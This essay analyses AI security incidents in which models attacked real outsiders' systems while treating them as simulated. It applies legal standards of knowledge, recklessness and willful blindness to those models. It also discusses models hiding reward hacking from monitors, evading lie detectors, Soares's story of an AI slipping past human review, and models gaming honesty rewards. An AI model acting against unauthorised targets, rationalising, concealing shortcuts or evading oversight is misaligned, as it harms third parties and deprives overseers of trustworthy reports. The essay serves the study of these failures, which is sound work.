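In its trace, Mythos 5 explicitly called the environment simulated at 234 actions. At 44 of these (19%), the written descriptions contained a signal that the environment was real, although nothing in the surrounding text said so. The other tool found that words of uncertainty, such as "perhaps", were active at 11.6% of text positions where the model was calling the environment simulated, slightly more than the 8.2% in a comparison set. Of the 2,430 answers that called the model's actions harmless, 103 (4%) had descriptions with stable signs of rationalisation.

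Anthropic regards these results as weakly suggestive and inconclusive on their own. The first tool can make things up, and the second scores single words, and those scores are hard to interpret. A description such as "building a justification for continuing" also has an innocent reading, because the model was writing an argument for why it could continue. Likewise, a description that calls a web page real may reflect how the page looked rather than what the model thought of it.

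### The model that checked and the model that did not ask

The internal research model, roughly as capable as Mythos 5, took the question of whether the internet was real much more seriously. After its target went offline, it used about 50,000 tokens to test this. It found genuine security certificates, which suggested that the internet was real, but some replies seemed to arrive implausibly fast. It concluded that it was inside a sealed copy of the internet.

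The model's reading of the evidence was biased, though less so than Mythos 5's. In its trace, it treated 31% of the evidence from this period as signs of a real system, while a fresh copy treated 66% that way. When Anthropic replayed the period, the model reached the wrong conclusion 75% of the time. When questioned later, it admitted at least some bias in every answer, and in 28% it changed its mind and concluded that the internet was real.

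Near the end of the run, the model recognised a real company and stopped attacking it, but it backed off in only 5.5% of re-runs from that point. Its behaviour was more reassuring when Anthropic offered it a way to end the task without penalty. From the moment its target disappeared, it took the offer within four turns every time. It seems to have preferred stopping to attacking strangers, as long as stopping counted as an acceptable result.

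Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real. In its trace, it described a real website with real users, and when asked, it said 89% of the time that the company was real. But it wrongly assumed that the company had agreed to take part, because the company's website was reachable from the exercise and its name matched. Anthropic found that the model questioned who owned the system or whether it was authorised to attack in only 1.5% of re-runs.

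Opus 4.7 acted against the company in about 69% of unmodified re-runs. Adding evidence that the company was real made no difference, but adding evidence about permission did. When a banner on the system prohibited access, the rate fell to about 23%, and in nearly all of those cases the model only read data. When an instruction from the operator prohibited access, the rate fell to zero. This suggests that the model might have behaved much better if it had checked whether it had permission.

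### Other explanations

Mythos 5 may have continued its attack mainly because it had already started. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% when three of its own turns came in between. Anthropic found the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied in depth. A model that continues for this reason has not chosen to stay ignorant, although it may still be ignoring a risk.

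On long tasks, a model periodically replaces its history with a summary. In the British incident, the summary called real people "personas", so Mythos 5 may later have read its own guess that they were simulated as an established fact. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Järviniemi and colleagues removed such words before their experiments and the model still attacked.

Many of Claude's training environments are simulated, so a model that assumes it is in a simulation whenever it is unsure will usually have been right. Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest conduct on the grounds that the environment was simulated in about 0.025% of its reinforcement learning episodes. This became rarer as training went on, and Anthropic could not identify a single root cause.

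A model that strongly expects to be in a simulation could sincerely but wrongly believe that a real system is simulated. Suppose a model starts with a credence of 0.01 that the internet is real, and then finds something 50 times more likely on the real internet than in a simulation. Its credence should rise to about 0.34. A second, independent finding of the same strength should raise it to about 0.96. Mythos 5 saw far more than two such signs, but they count as independent only if a simulation would have to fake each one separately. If the model supposed that someone had copied the entire internet perfectly, it would have expected every sign it saw, and no ordinary evidence could have changed its mind. That theory is weak because it is unlikely that anyone would build such a copy for a security exercise.

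Anthropic had wrongly told the models that they had no internet access, so a simulation was the natural explanation for the websites they found. Security exercises also often include realistic details. This is the best defence of the models, and it is a good reason to forgive their first impressions, but it is a much weaker excuse after hundreds of further actions. It also doesn't apply to the British incident, where AISI had deliberately enabled internet access and Mythos 5 still described real people as simulated.

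### Which statements could have deceived anyone?

In the original runs, the models alternated between reasoning and action, and nobody asked them whether their targets were real. Their private reasoning was not a statement to anyone, and Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being dishonest or misleading in it. Only the answers the models gave when researchers inserted questions afterwards could deceive someone about whether the targets were real. Those answers were at most attempts at deception in the traditional sense, because the researchers already knew the truth.

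Private reasoning can still mislead people who read it. The models' reasoning helped persuade Anthropic in July that they held a simple false belief. It would also have misled one of Anthropic's automated monitors, which flagged about 50% of Mythos 5's actions when it could not read the reasoning, but only about 1% when it could. That might be enough to make the reasoning deceptive under a definition such as Tarsney's, which depends only on the effect on the audience, but the traditional definition also requires that Mythos 5 wrote the reasoning to mislead its readers.

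The case against the inserted answers is stronger. The difference between private and ordinary answers suggests that in about 14% of cases, Mythos 5 left out a concern it would have admitted in private. But the word "private" may itself prompt a confession, and the model still did not acknowledge possible harm in 73% of private answers.

Anthropic also argues that because some of Mythos 5's answers contradicted each other, at least one of them could not be an honest report of its beliefs. But contradictory answers can each be sincere, since people sometimes revise a figure after thinking again, and a model's apparent beliefs can be unstable. The direction of the revisions is more suspicious, because the model tended to become surer that it was doing no harm just when someone pointed out that harm would be a reason to stop.

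Under Derry v. Peek, Mythos 5's answers were not fraudulent if it believed them, however badly it had reasoned, but they could be if it had merely stopped caring whether they were true. The evidence is not enough to tell which was the case. The internal research model's denials look more sincere, because it had investigated and readily admitted its bias when challenged. Opus 4.7 was wrong to say it had permission, but in the exchange Anthropic published it also said it thought taking part in the exercise was authorisation enough, so a reader could see how weak its reason was.

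In the British incident, Mythos 5 knew that the accounts were fake, so it met the knowledge condition for what it said through them. But it may not have known that a real person would read what it said. If it thought the maintainer was simulated, it arguably did not intend to create a false belief in anyone.

### The verdict on each model

The four models made different mistakes, but in each case the targets belonged to outsiders who had not agreed to take part. The table shows whether each model knew this during the original incident, or whether a court could treat it as knowing. It applies the standards as if the models were people.

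| Model | Actual knowledge | Willful blindness under Global-Tech | Recklessness | Constructive knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Not shown. It gave a probability of 5% or less when asked | Not shown. Neither a strong enough suspicion nor an act of avoidance is clear | Probably. It identified the risk and went ahead | Yes. Fresh copies read most of the evidence correctly |
| Internal research model | Only near the end, when it stopped | No. It investigated at length | Doubtful. It seems to have believed its conclusion | Probably. It had enough evidence but misread it |
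| Opus 4.7 | No. It knew the company was real but assumed it had agreed | No. It hardly considered the question | Possibly. It saw some risk when asked | Yes. Asking who had given permission would have exposed the mistake |
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Not shown | No. It rarely doubted its targets and did not avoid an answer | Possibly, for a short time | Probably. It had noticed that the machines might be unrelated |

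Recklessness here has the Model Penal Code's meaning, which requires awareness of a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Anthropic uses the word more broadly, for a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. Opus 4.7 was clearly reckless in Anthropic's sense, but whether it was reckless under the Code depends on whether it was aware of the risk during the attack. When asked afterwards what the system was, it gave an average probability of 25% that this was a real company unconnected to the exercise. That is a substantial risk, but the model may have estimated it only because someone asked.

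Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm most often soon after it committed to the plan, and hardly ever when it published the package more than a thousand actions later. If only its state of mind at publication counts, it may not have been reckless, because it may have persuaded itself by then that there was no danger. It seems fairer to consider all of its conduct, because it had recognised the danger while it still had plenty of time to stop. A 5% chance of harming strangers is also substantial when the only benefit is success in a test.

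The case for constructive knowledge does not depend on what Mythos 5 suspected. Anthropic thought a human participant would have realized, from the lengths the model went to, that this was no longer just an exercise. Comparable models also did better when Anthropic gave them the transcript up to the point where Mythos 5 committed to its plan. On the next turn, the less capable Opus 4.8 declined to proceed in about 80% of runs, while Mythos 5 declined in about 23%. The gap is wide, though a single turn is a limited test.

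The internal research model is harder to judge by its own standard. Fresh copies read most of the individual findings correctly, but the model usually reached the wrong conclusion when it worked through the whole period again. A careful human professional would probably still have given the genuine certificates more weight, or asked the organisers before attacking unfamiliar machines. Anthropic has examined the Opus 4.6 incident much less closely, so the verdicts on that model are the least certain. Opus 4.6 considered in only about 1% of its reasoning blocks that its targets might be unrelated, and it repeatedly tried to abandon the task.

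### Was Mythos 5 willfully blind?

The table implies that Mythos 5 fits recklessness and constructive knowledge better than it fits Global-Tech, though there is a reasonable argument against this. Weak evidence of a real internet did not change the model's conduct, but a plain statement did. A decisive test was therefore one of the few things that could have made Mythos 5 abandon its plan, and it never ran one. It had an incentive to avoid such a test, just as the scan agent would have an incentive to leave a log closed. When questioners pressed Mythos 5, it also lowered its estimate of the danger instead of investigating.

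However, an incentive does not prove that the model acted on it. Global-Tech requires belief in a high probability, and the only figures Mythos 5 gave were very low. It may not have reported them honestly, but the readings of its activations are too weak to support a high figure. There is also no clear act of avoidance like Pentalpha's silence towards its lawyer. Mythos 5 did not block a source of information, mislead anyone who was checking on its behalf, or write that a test might force it to stop.

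A deeper mismatch is that willful blindness mainly concerns evidence a person has declined to collect, while Mythos 5 had already collected plenty. Its main failure was in how it interpreted that evidence, like an agent that opens the log and decides the fault is routine rather than one that leaves the log closed. "Motivated reasoning" is therefore a more accurate description, although either term would explain why the model held a convenient belief.

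Other courts might be stricter. The False Claims Act requires only awareness of a substantial risk and an intentional failure to check. Under that standard, the fact that Mythos 5 asked whether the internet was real and then moved on would be strong evidence against it. Under the Canadian rule in Sansregret, its later belief in a simulation would be no defence if it had seen the need to inquire and preferred not to know. The trace supports the claim that it saw the need, but is weak evidence that it preferred not to know, because a tendency to continue with the task would explain the failure to check about as well.

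A version of the reward-reversal audit could distinguish between the two explanations. Researchers could offer Mythos 5 a quick, reliable test of whether the internet is real, and vary only whether a finding that it is real would end the task.

### Independent review

Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which built the models. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others can check its analysis, and has signed an agreement with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, for an independent investigation. The agreement gives METR wide access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks, with an option to extend.

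METR does not appear to have published the results by early December 2026. Its related *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on October 20, relied solely on that report and did not investigate the incidents.

The work of Järviniemi and colleagues is the closest thing to an outside check for now. They discussed their findings with Anthropic but ran their own experiments on a different incident. They also concluded that Mythos 5 probably engages in motivated reasoning, most likely because it is trying to complete its tasks. AISI is giving METR its transcripts too.

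## What happens when a standard is adopted

When developers or courts adopt a standard, they change the conduct they want to judge. A model in training learns whatever behaviour the standard leaves unpunished, and a company may decide not to run a test if it would have to act on the result.

### How large a penalty makes looking worthwhile?

Training that punishes only known falsehoods can reward the scan agent for not opening the log. Developers could instead penalise every false all-clear, whatever the agent knew. In training they can plant the faults themselves, so they would know which all-clears were false without having to work out what the agent believed.

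Suppose, as before, that the agent earns 1 for reporting "clean" and nothing for reporting a fault, and never lies about what it has read. It puts the chance of a fault at c, opening the log costs it k, and each false all-clear costs it a penalty of N. On average, it earns 1 − c − k if it opens the log and 1 − cN if it reports "clean" without looking. Opening the log is therefore better if

N > 1 + k/c.

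If opening the log lowers an agent's reward by 0.01, a penalty of 1.02 is enough when the agent's credence is 0.7, but the penalty has to exceed 2 when its credence is 0.01. These figures double if the trainers notice only half of the false all-clears.

Larger penalties also encourage needless checks. Under the same formula, the agent will open every log where it puts the probability of a fault above k/(N − 1). That threshold falls from 1% with a penalty of 2 to 0.1% with a penalty of 11, at which point the agent would open logs it considers almost certain to be clean.

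Developers could also reward an agent for admitting that it hasn't looked, but models can exploit that too. In February 2026, Anthropic undid three days of training on Mythos Preview, partly because the model kept gaming a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. For the scan, developers would be safer rewarding only a specific admission, such as "I have not opened the log", and rewarding it less than opening the log.

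### Deception without deceptive thoughts

Some researchers hope to prevent deception by training models not to think about it. In *Deep Deceptiveness*, Soares (2023) argues that a system could reach the same result by other routes. His example is a deliberately fanciful story about an AI that sends experiments to a biology lab. Training has given the AI an internal filter that shuts down any thought leading towards deception.

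1. Long instructions cause delays because the lab's staff stop to review them. The AI cannot consider this explanation, because thinking about review is a step towards evading it.
2. From the pattern of past delays, it estimates a more than 1% chance that its latest instructions will lock up the lab for 200 years. It treats this as an ordinary technical obstacle.
3. It notices that the delays are related to how the staff behave on a given day. Its next thoughts resemble deception, so the filter stops them.
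4. A general troubleshooting routine notices the interruption and translates the problem into an abstract graph. Points in the graph stand for members of staff, and numbers represent how carefully each one checks. The filter has never had to work on graphs.
5. The AI searches the graph and finds a solution, which is to wait for a particular weekday and send about a dozen much smaller requests first.

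The plan gets the instructions past the staff with less scrutiny, although the AI never thought about deceiving anyone. Soares concludes that deceptiveness "is not a simple property of thoughts". As long as deceiving the staff would help the AI reach its goals, any general problem-solving skill might lead it to deceive them. Developers cannot train away a skill such as looking at a problem from another angle without crippling the AI.

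Willful blindness does not describe this AI well, because its training determined what it could not think about. It is also hard to call the AI ignorant, since its graph recorded how carefully each person checked. The developers have less of an excuse, because they installed the filter and could have foreseen that it might hide the AI's reasons as well as prevent bad plans.

Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center made several objections to a draft. He thought that most people who want honest AI hope to train it to report its internal workings faithfully, not just penalise deception. Soares replied that he had met researchers at major laboratories who thought penalties alone might well work. He also expected the same difficulty with faithful reporting, because a system can understand its own workings without caring about reporting them. But he conceded that some readers would find an example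 about faithful reporting more convincing.

Xu also asked why the AI would use a graph rather than "something far more mundane". Soares called this a fine question but left it open. The scan agent example suggests an answer, because leaving a file closed is a mundane way to avoid a forbidden thought. If an agent never reads about a fault, it doesn't have to think about hiding it, so a filter on deceptive thoughts would have nothing to detect.

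A reply titled *Thoughts On (Solving) Deep Deception* describes a real example from 2000 that involved no thinking. The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to stop simulated organisms from reproducing faster, so he tested each mutant in isolation and deleted it if it reproduced faster than its parent. Organisms eventually evolved that paused their reproduction during the test and resumed it afterwards. He finally succeeded by watching for the unwanted result itself and stopping it as it began.

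That supports penalising false all-clears directly rather than the thoughts behind them. Such penalties fit one of the two remedies Soares proposes, which is to make sure deception would not help the system. The other is to understand the system well enough to notice when harmless patterns of thought start to combine into deception. The first remedy is easier to apply to the scan than to most tasks, because developers know where they planted the faults. They would have much more trouble detecting a false report about a question that nobody can check.

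### Training with a lie detector

Researchers have tested part of the worry raised by Soares's thought experiment. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) trained small Llama models to answer questions such as whether an app had recently had any problems. The prompt always contained the truth. Each of the roughly 65,000 examples in their dataset paired a truthful answer with a deceptive one, and they used 5% of the dataset to train a lie detector on a model's activations.

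The detector then helped label the remaining examples. A truthful answer earned 1, a lie the detector caught earned −1, and a lie it missed earned 2. This imitates human raters who prefer a pleasant lie unless something alerts them to it. If the detector catches a share t of lies, the average lie earns 2 − 3t, so lying at random earns more than telling the truth only if the detector catches less than a third of lies. A model can earn more by learning which lies the detector misses.

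How often the models lied depended on the training method. GRPO, which lets a model try out its own answers, produced some models that lied in over 85% of their answers and evaded the detector. It produced honest models if the detector caught enough lies, or if the researchers penalised the model strongly enough for drifting from its original behaviour. DPO, which learns from a fixed set of answers, gives a model fewer chances to discover new lies. Its models lied in under 25% of answers at realistic detection rates.

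A missed lie therefore does more harm in training than in an investigation, because training rewards the lie and the model may repeat it. The experiment does not show how training affects avoidance, since every model had the truth in its prompt and could not leave it unread. But a detector trained on such lies might not react to an agent that has never seen the fault. In that case, training against the detector would encourage agents to leave the log closed.

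### Google's penalty on written reasoning

A penalty can also make a model stop mentioning its conduct. Google analysed a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking, or scoring well without doing the task as intended, also applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

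The 61% figure measures wording, so it does not mean that openly discussed shortcuts fell by that much. If shortcuts rose by 26%, as those features did, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Openly discussed shortcuts would have fallen only from about 89 to 80, while silent ones would have risen from about 11 to 46.

This was a small training run and not part of any released model, but Google also did a similar run in which the penalty was calculated without access to the reasoning. In that run, the model discussed shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty likely caused the silence in the first run.

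The result means that a silent trace gives an assessor weaker evidence of honesty. Suppose 95% of honest solutions also come with no mention of shortcuts. At the start of training, silence was about 8.5 times as likely from an honest solution as from a shortcut (0.95/0.112). By the end, it was only about 2.6 times as likely (0.95/0.364).

The model may have still known it was taking shortcuts and learned to hide this, but the figures would look the same if it had stopped considering whether its solutions were shortcuts. The figures also reveal little about avoided knowledge, because a shortcut is something the model does itself. There was no separate fact, like a fault in a log, that it could have looked up but did not. To test for avoidance, researchers would need to apply the same penalty to an agent with an unopened log and count how often the agent opens it.

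Developers can put this kind of pressure on a model without meaning to. Anthropic found that it had accidentally trained on written reasoning in a fraction of its runs, and traced the problem to misconfigured software. In April 2026, it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month while it rebuilt the system.

### Training that reduced motivated reasoning

There is also evidence that training can help. After the security incidents, Anthropic compared two versions of Mythos 5 trained from the same unfinished model. One had received more alignment training, including tasks that a real obstacle made impossible. The model earned a reward on those tasks only if it accepted failure and did not try to get around the obstacle. Similar training might remove a scan agent's reason to avoid its log.

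Anthropic tested both versions in 12 simulated scenarios designed to provoke motivated reasoning. Another model graded the severity from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst.

| Version | Average score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Unfinished model that both started from | 5.2 | 6 |
| More alignment training | 2.8 | 2 |
| Mythos 5 as released | 4.1 | 4 |

The version with more alignment training improved by about 2.4 points, and the released one by 1.1. The result is based on only twelve scenarios scored by a model, although Anthropic's staff reviewed individual transcripts and thought the scores looked well calibrated. Anthropic had also chosen scenarios that drew motivated reasoning from Mythos 5 and its other models, which could make the released version look worse than it would on a fresh set.

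The two versions also differed in that only the released one had lost reward for asking unnecessary clarifying questions. A model that loses reward for asking may learn to proceed without the answers, so this change could explain part of the gap. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a method for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Such a measurement could separate the effects of the two changes.

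Anthropic dropped the alignment tasks partly because of weak evidence that they made the model lazy, and its employees found the resulting version much more usable. It now considers that decision a mistake and doubts that the tasks caused much laziness. But rewarding a model for accepting failure carries a risk. Among the training episodes in which Anthropic detected motivated reasoning by Mythos 5, 18.6% involved a made-up excuse to give up. A scan agent could learn to claim falsely that it could not open a log.

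### Why a developer might not test

Developers face a similar choice about testing their own products. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new scan agent habitually leaves suspicious logs unopened. If the developer sells an agent with this habit, its clients will lose $50 million. A round of tests costs $1 million and detects the habit, if it exists, 90% of the time. Fixing the habit costs $10 million. The table gives the developer's average costs under three rules, assuming that it fixes any problem it finds and that a court would consider one round of tests reasonable.

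| The developer pays for clients' losses if | Cost if it does not test | Cost if it tests |
|---|---|---|
| It actually knew of the habit | $0 | $2.8 million |
| It should have known of the habit | $10 million | $2.8 million |
| The habit caused the losses, whatever it knew | $10 million | $3.8 million |

Under the actual-knowledge rule, not testing is the cheapest option, even though testing would save clients $9 million on average. The other two rules make testing worthwhile.

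A should-have-known rule can also lead to too much testing, because developers cannot be sure what a court will later consider reasonable. Suppose a second round of tests would reduce the remaining chance of the habit from 2% to 1%, cost about $1.1 million including occasional repairs, and save clients an average of $500,000. If the developer must pay triple damages, as under the False Claims Act, and thinks there is a 50% chance that a court will call one round inadequate, its average liability after one round is $1.5 million, so it would run the second round to protect itself.

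California's recent laws contain both kinds of rule. Its 2025 law on companion chatbots imposes some duties only towards users the operator knows are minors, which gives an operator a reason not to find out users' ages. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, also from 2025, prohibits developers of the most advanced models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The Act exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that sincerely but carelessly called its model safe could therefore break it without committing fraud under Derry.

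No federal law specifically requires chatbot companies to test whether their products harm children, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026). The advocacy group wants Congress to make companies take precautions against "reasonably foreseeable harms to minors", evaluate their chatbots' safety for minors and publish the results. Foreseeability is a form of constructive knowledge, so a company could not avoid the duty by staying ignorant.

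The group argues that such a law would probably have led OpenAI to discover a weakness in ChatGPT for Teens. In October, the nonprofit Common Sense Media found that the product did not reliably direct teenagers in crisis to a hotline or a professional. The group's argument is plausible, since outsiders found the problem by testing, but it depends on the law requiring the right test.

The requirement to evaluate and publish is an important addition to the duty of care because a general duty leaves each company to guess how much testing a court will expect. A specific list of tests reduces both excuses for ignorance and defensive over-testing. But companies may run only the tests on the list, and they may choose versions of those tests that are unlikely to find anything, much as Musselman relied on a consultant who was unlikely to give her a straight answer.

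### Matching the standard to its use

People may call a system deceptive in order to correct it in training, delay its release or hold a company liable, and a wrong verdict has different consequences in each case. Here, constructive knowledge also covers the simpler rule of penalising every false report that nothing is wrong, since developers can apply that rule without asking what the agent suspected.

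| Use of the label | Actual knowledge | Willful blindness | Constructive knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training signal | Misses avoidance, and so rewards it | Relies on tests of suspicion that the model may learn to evade | May teach needless checks and caveats |
| Release decision | Clears agents that never look | Clears careless agents whose reports are just as false | Delays some agents that made honest mistakes |
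| Legal liability | Rewards companies that do not test | Seldom condemns an honest company, but is hard to prove | Makes honest but careless companies pay |

Constructive knowledge is the best standard for training, as long as the developer keeps the penalty moderate. The developer can apply it by planting faults and recording which files the agent opens. Tests of whether the agent suspected something was wrong, such as probes and readings of its reasoning trace, are more useful if they stay out of training, because if a model learns to evade them, investigators can't rely on them either.

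**Release decision.** A developer deciding whether to release an agent needs to know how often its reports will be false, and the agent's state of mind matters mainly as a clue to that. The developer can also act on weaker evidence than a court. If F is the cost of a false accusation and M the cost of missing a real problem, it should act when the probability of a problem exceeds

F/(F + M).

If releasing an agent that avoids the truth is nine times as bad as a needless delay, the threshold is 10%. The assessor who was 54% sure that the scan agent suspected a fault would therefore have ample reason to delay its release and run the reward-reversal audit.

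The tests for release should differ from those that guided training. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* objects that Anthropic appeared to run the same tests on many snapshots of Claude 4 and use the results to steer its training. A model released after such a process will pass most of the tests because they shaped its training. If a developer tests 20 successive versions of an agent that avoids the truth, and each has an independent 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes by luck is about 88%.

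Models may also behave differently because they expect a test. OpenAI reports an increase in what it calls metagaming, or reasoning about how feedback or oversight works rather than about the task. It warns that models may stop expressing this reasoning openly. Records of which logs an agent opened in ordinary use are therefore better evidence than its conduct in an obvious test.

**Legal liability.** A court needs different standards for compensation and for fraud. Constructive knowledge suits compensation because the client has lost money whatever the developer suspected, and the prospect of paying damages gives the developer a reason to test. Fraud carries more stigma and often heavier penalties, so it makes sense to require proof that someone disbelieved the statement or deliberately avoided the truth. If a wrongful finding of fraud is three times as bad as a missed one, the threshold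 rises to 75%, and the assessor's 54% is not enough.

A label chosen for one purpose can cause trouble when someone uses it for another. Suppose a developer marks 5,000 training transcripts as "deceptive" because they contain false all-clears, regardless of what the agent knew. A client's lawyer could later present those labels as proof that the developer knew it was selling a dishonest agent. To avoid this, the developer might stop keeping records or stop testing. "False all-clear, log unopened" would be a safer label, because it describes what happened without implying anything about what the agent knew.
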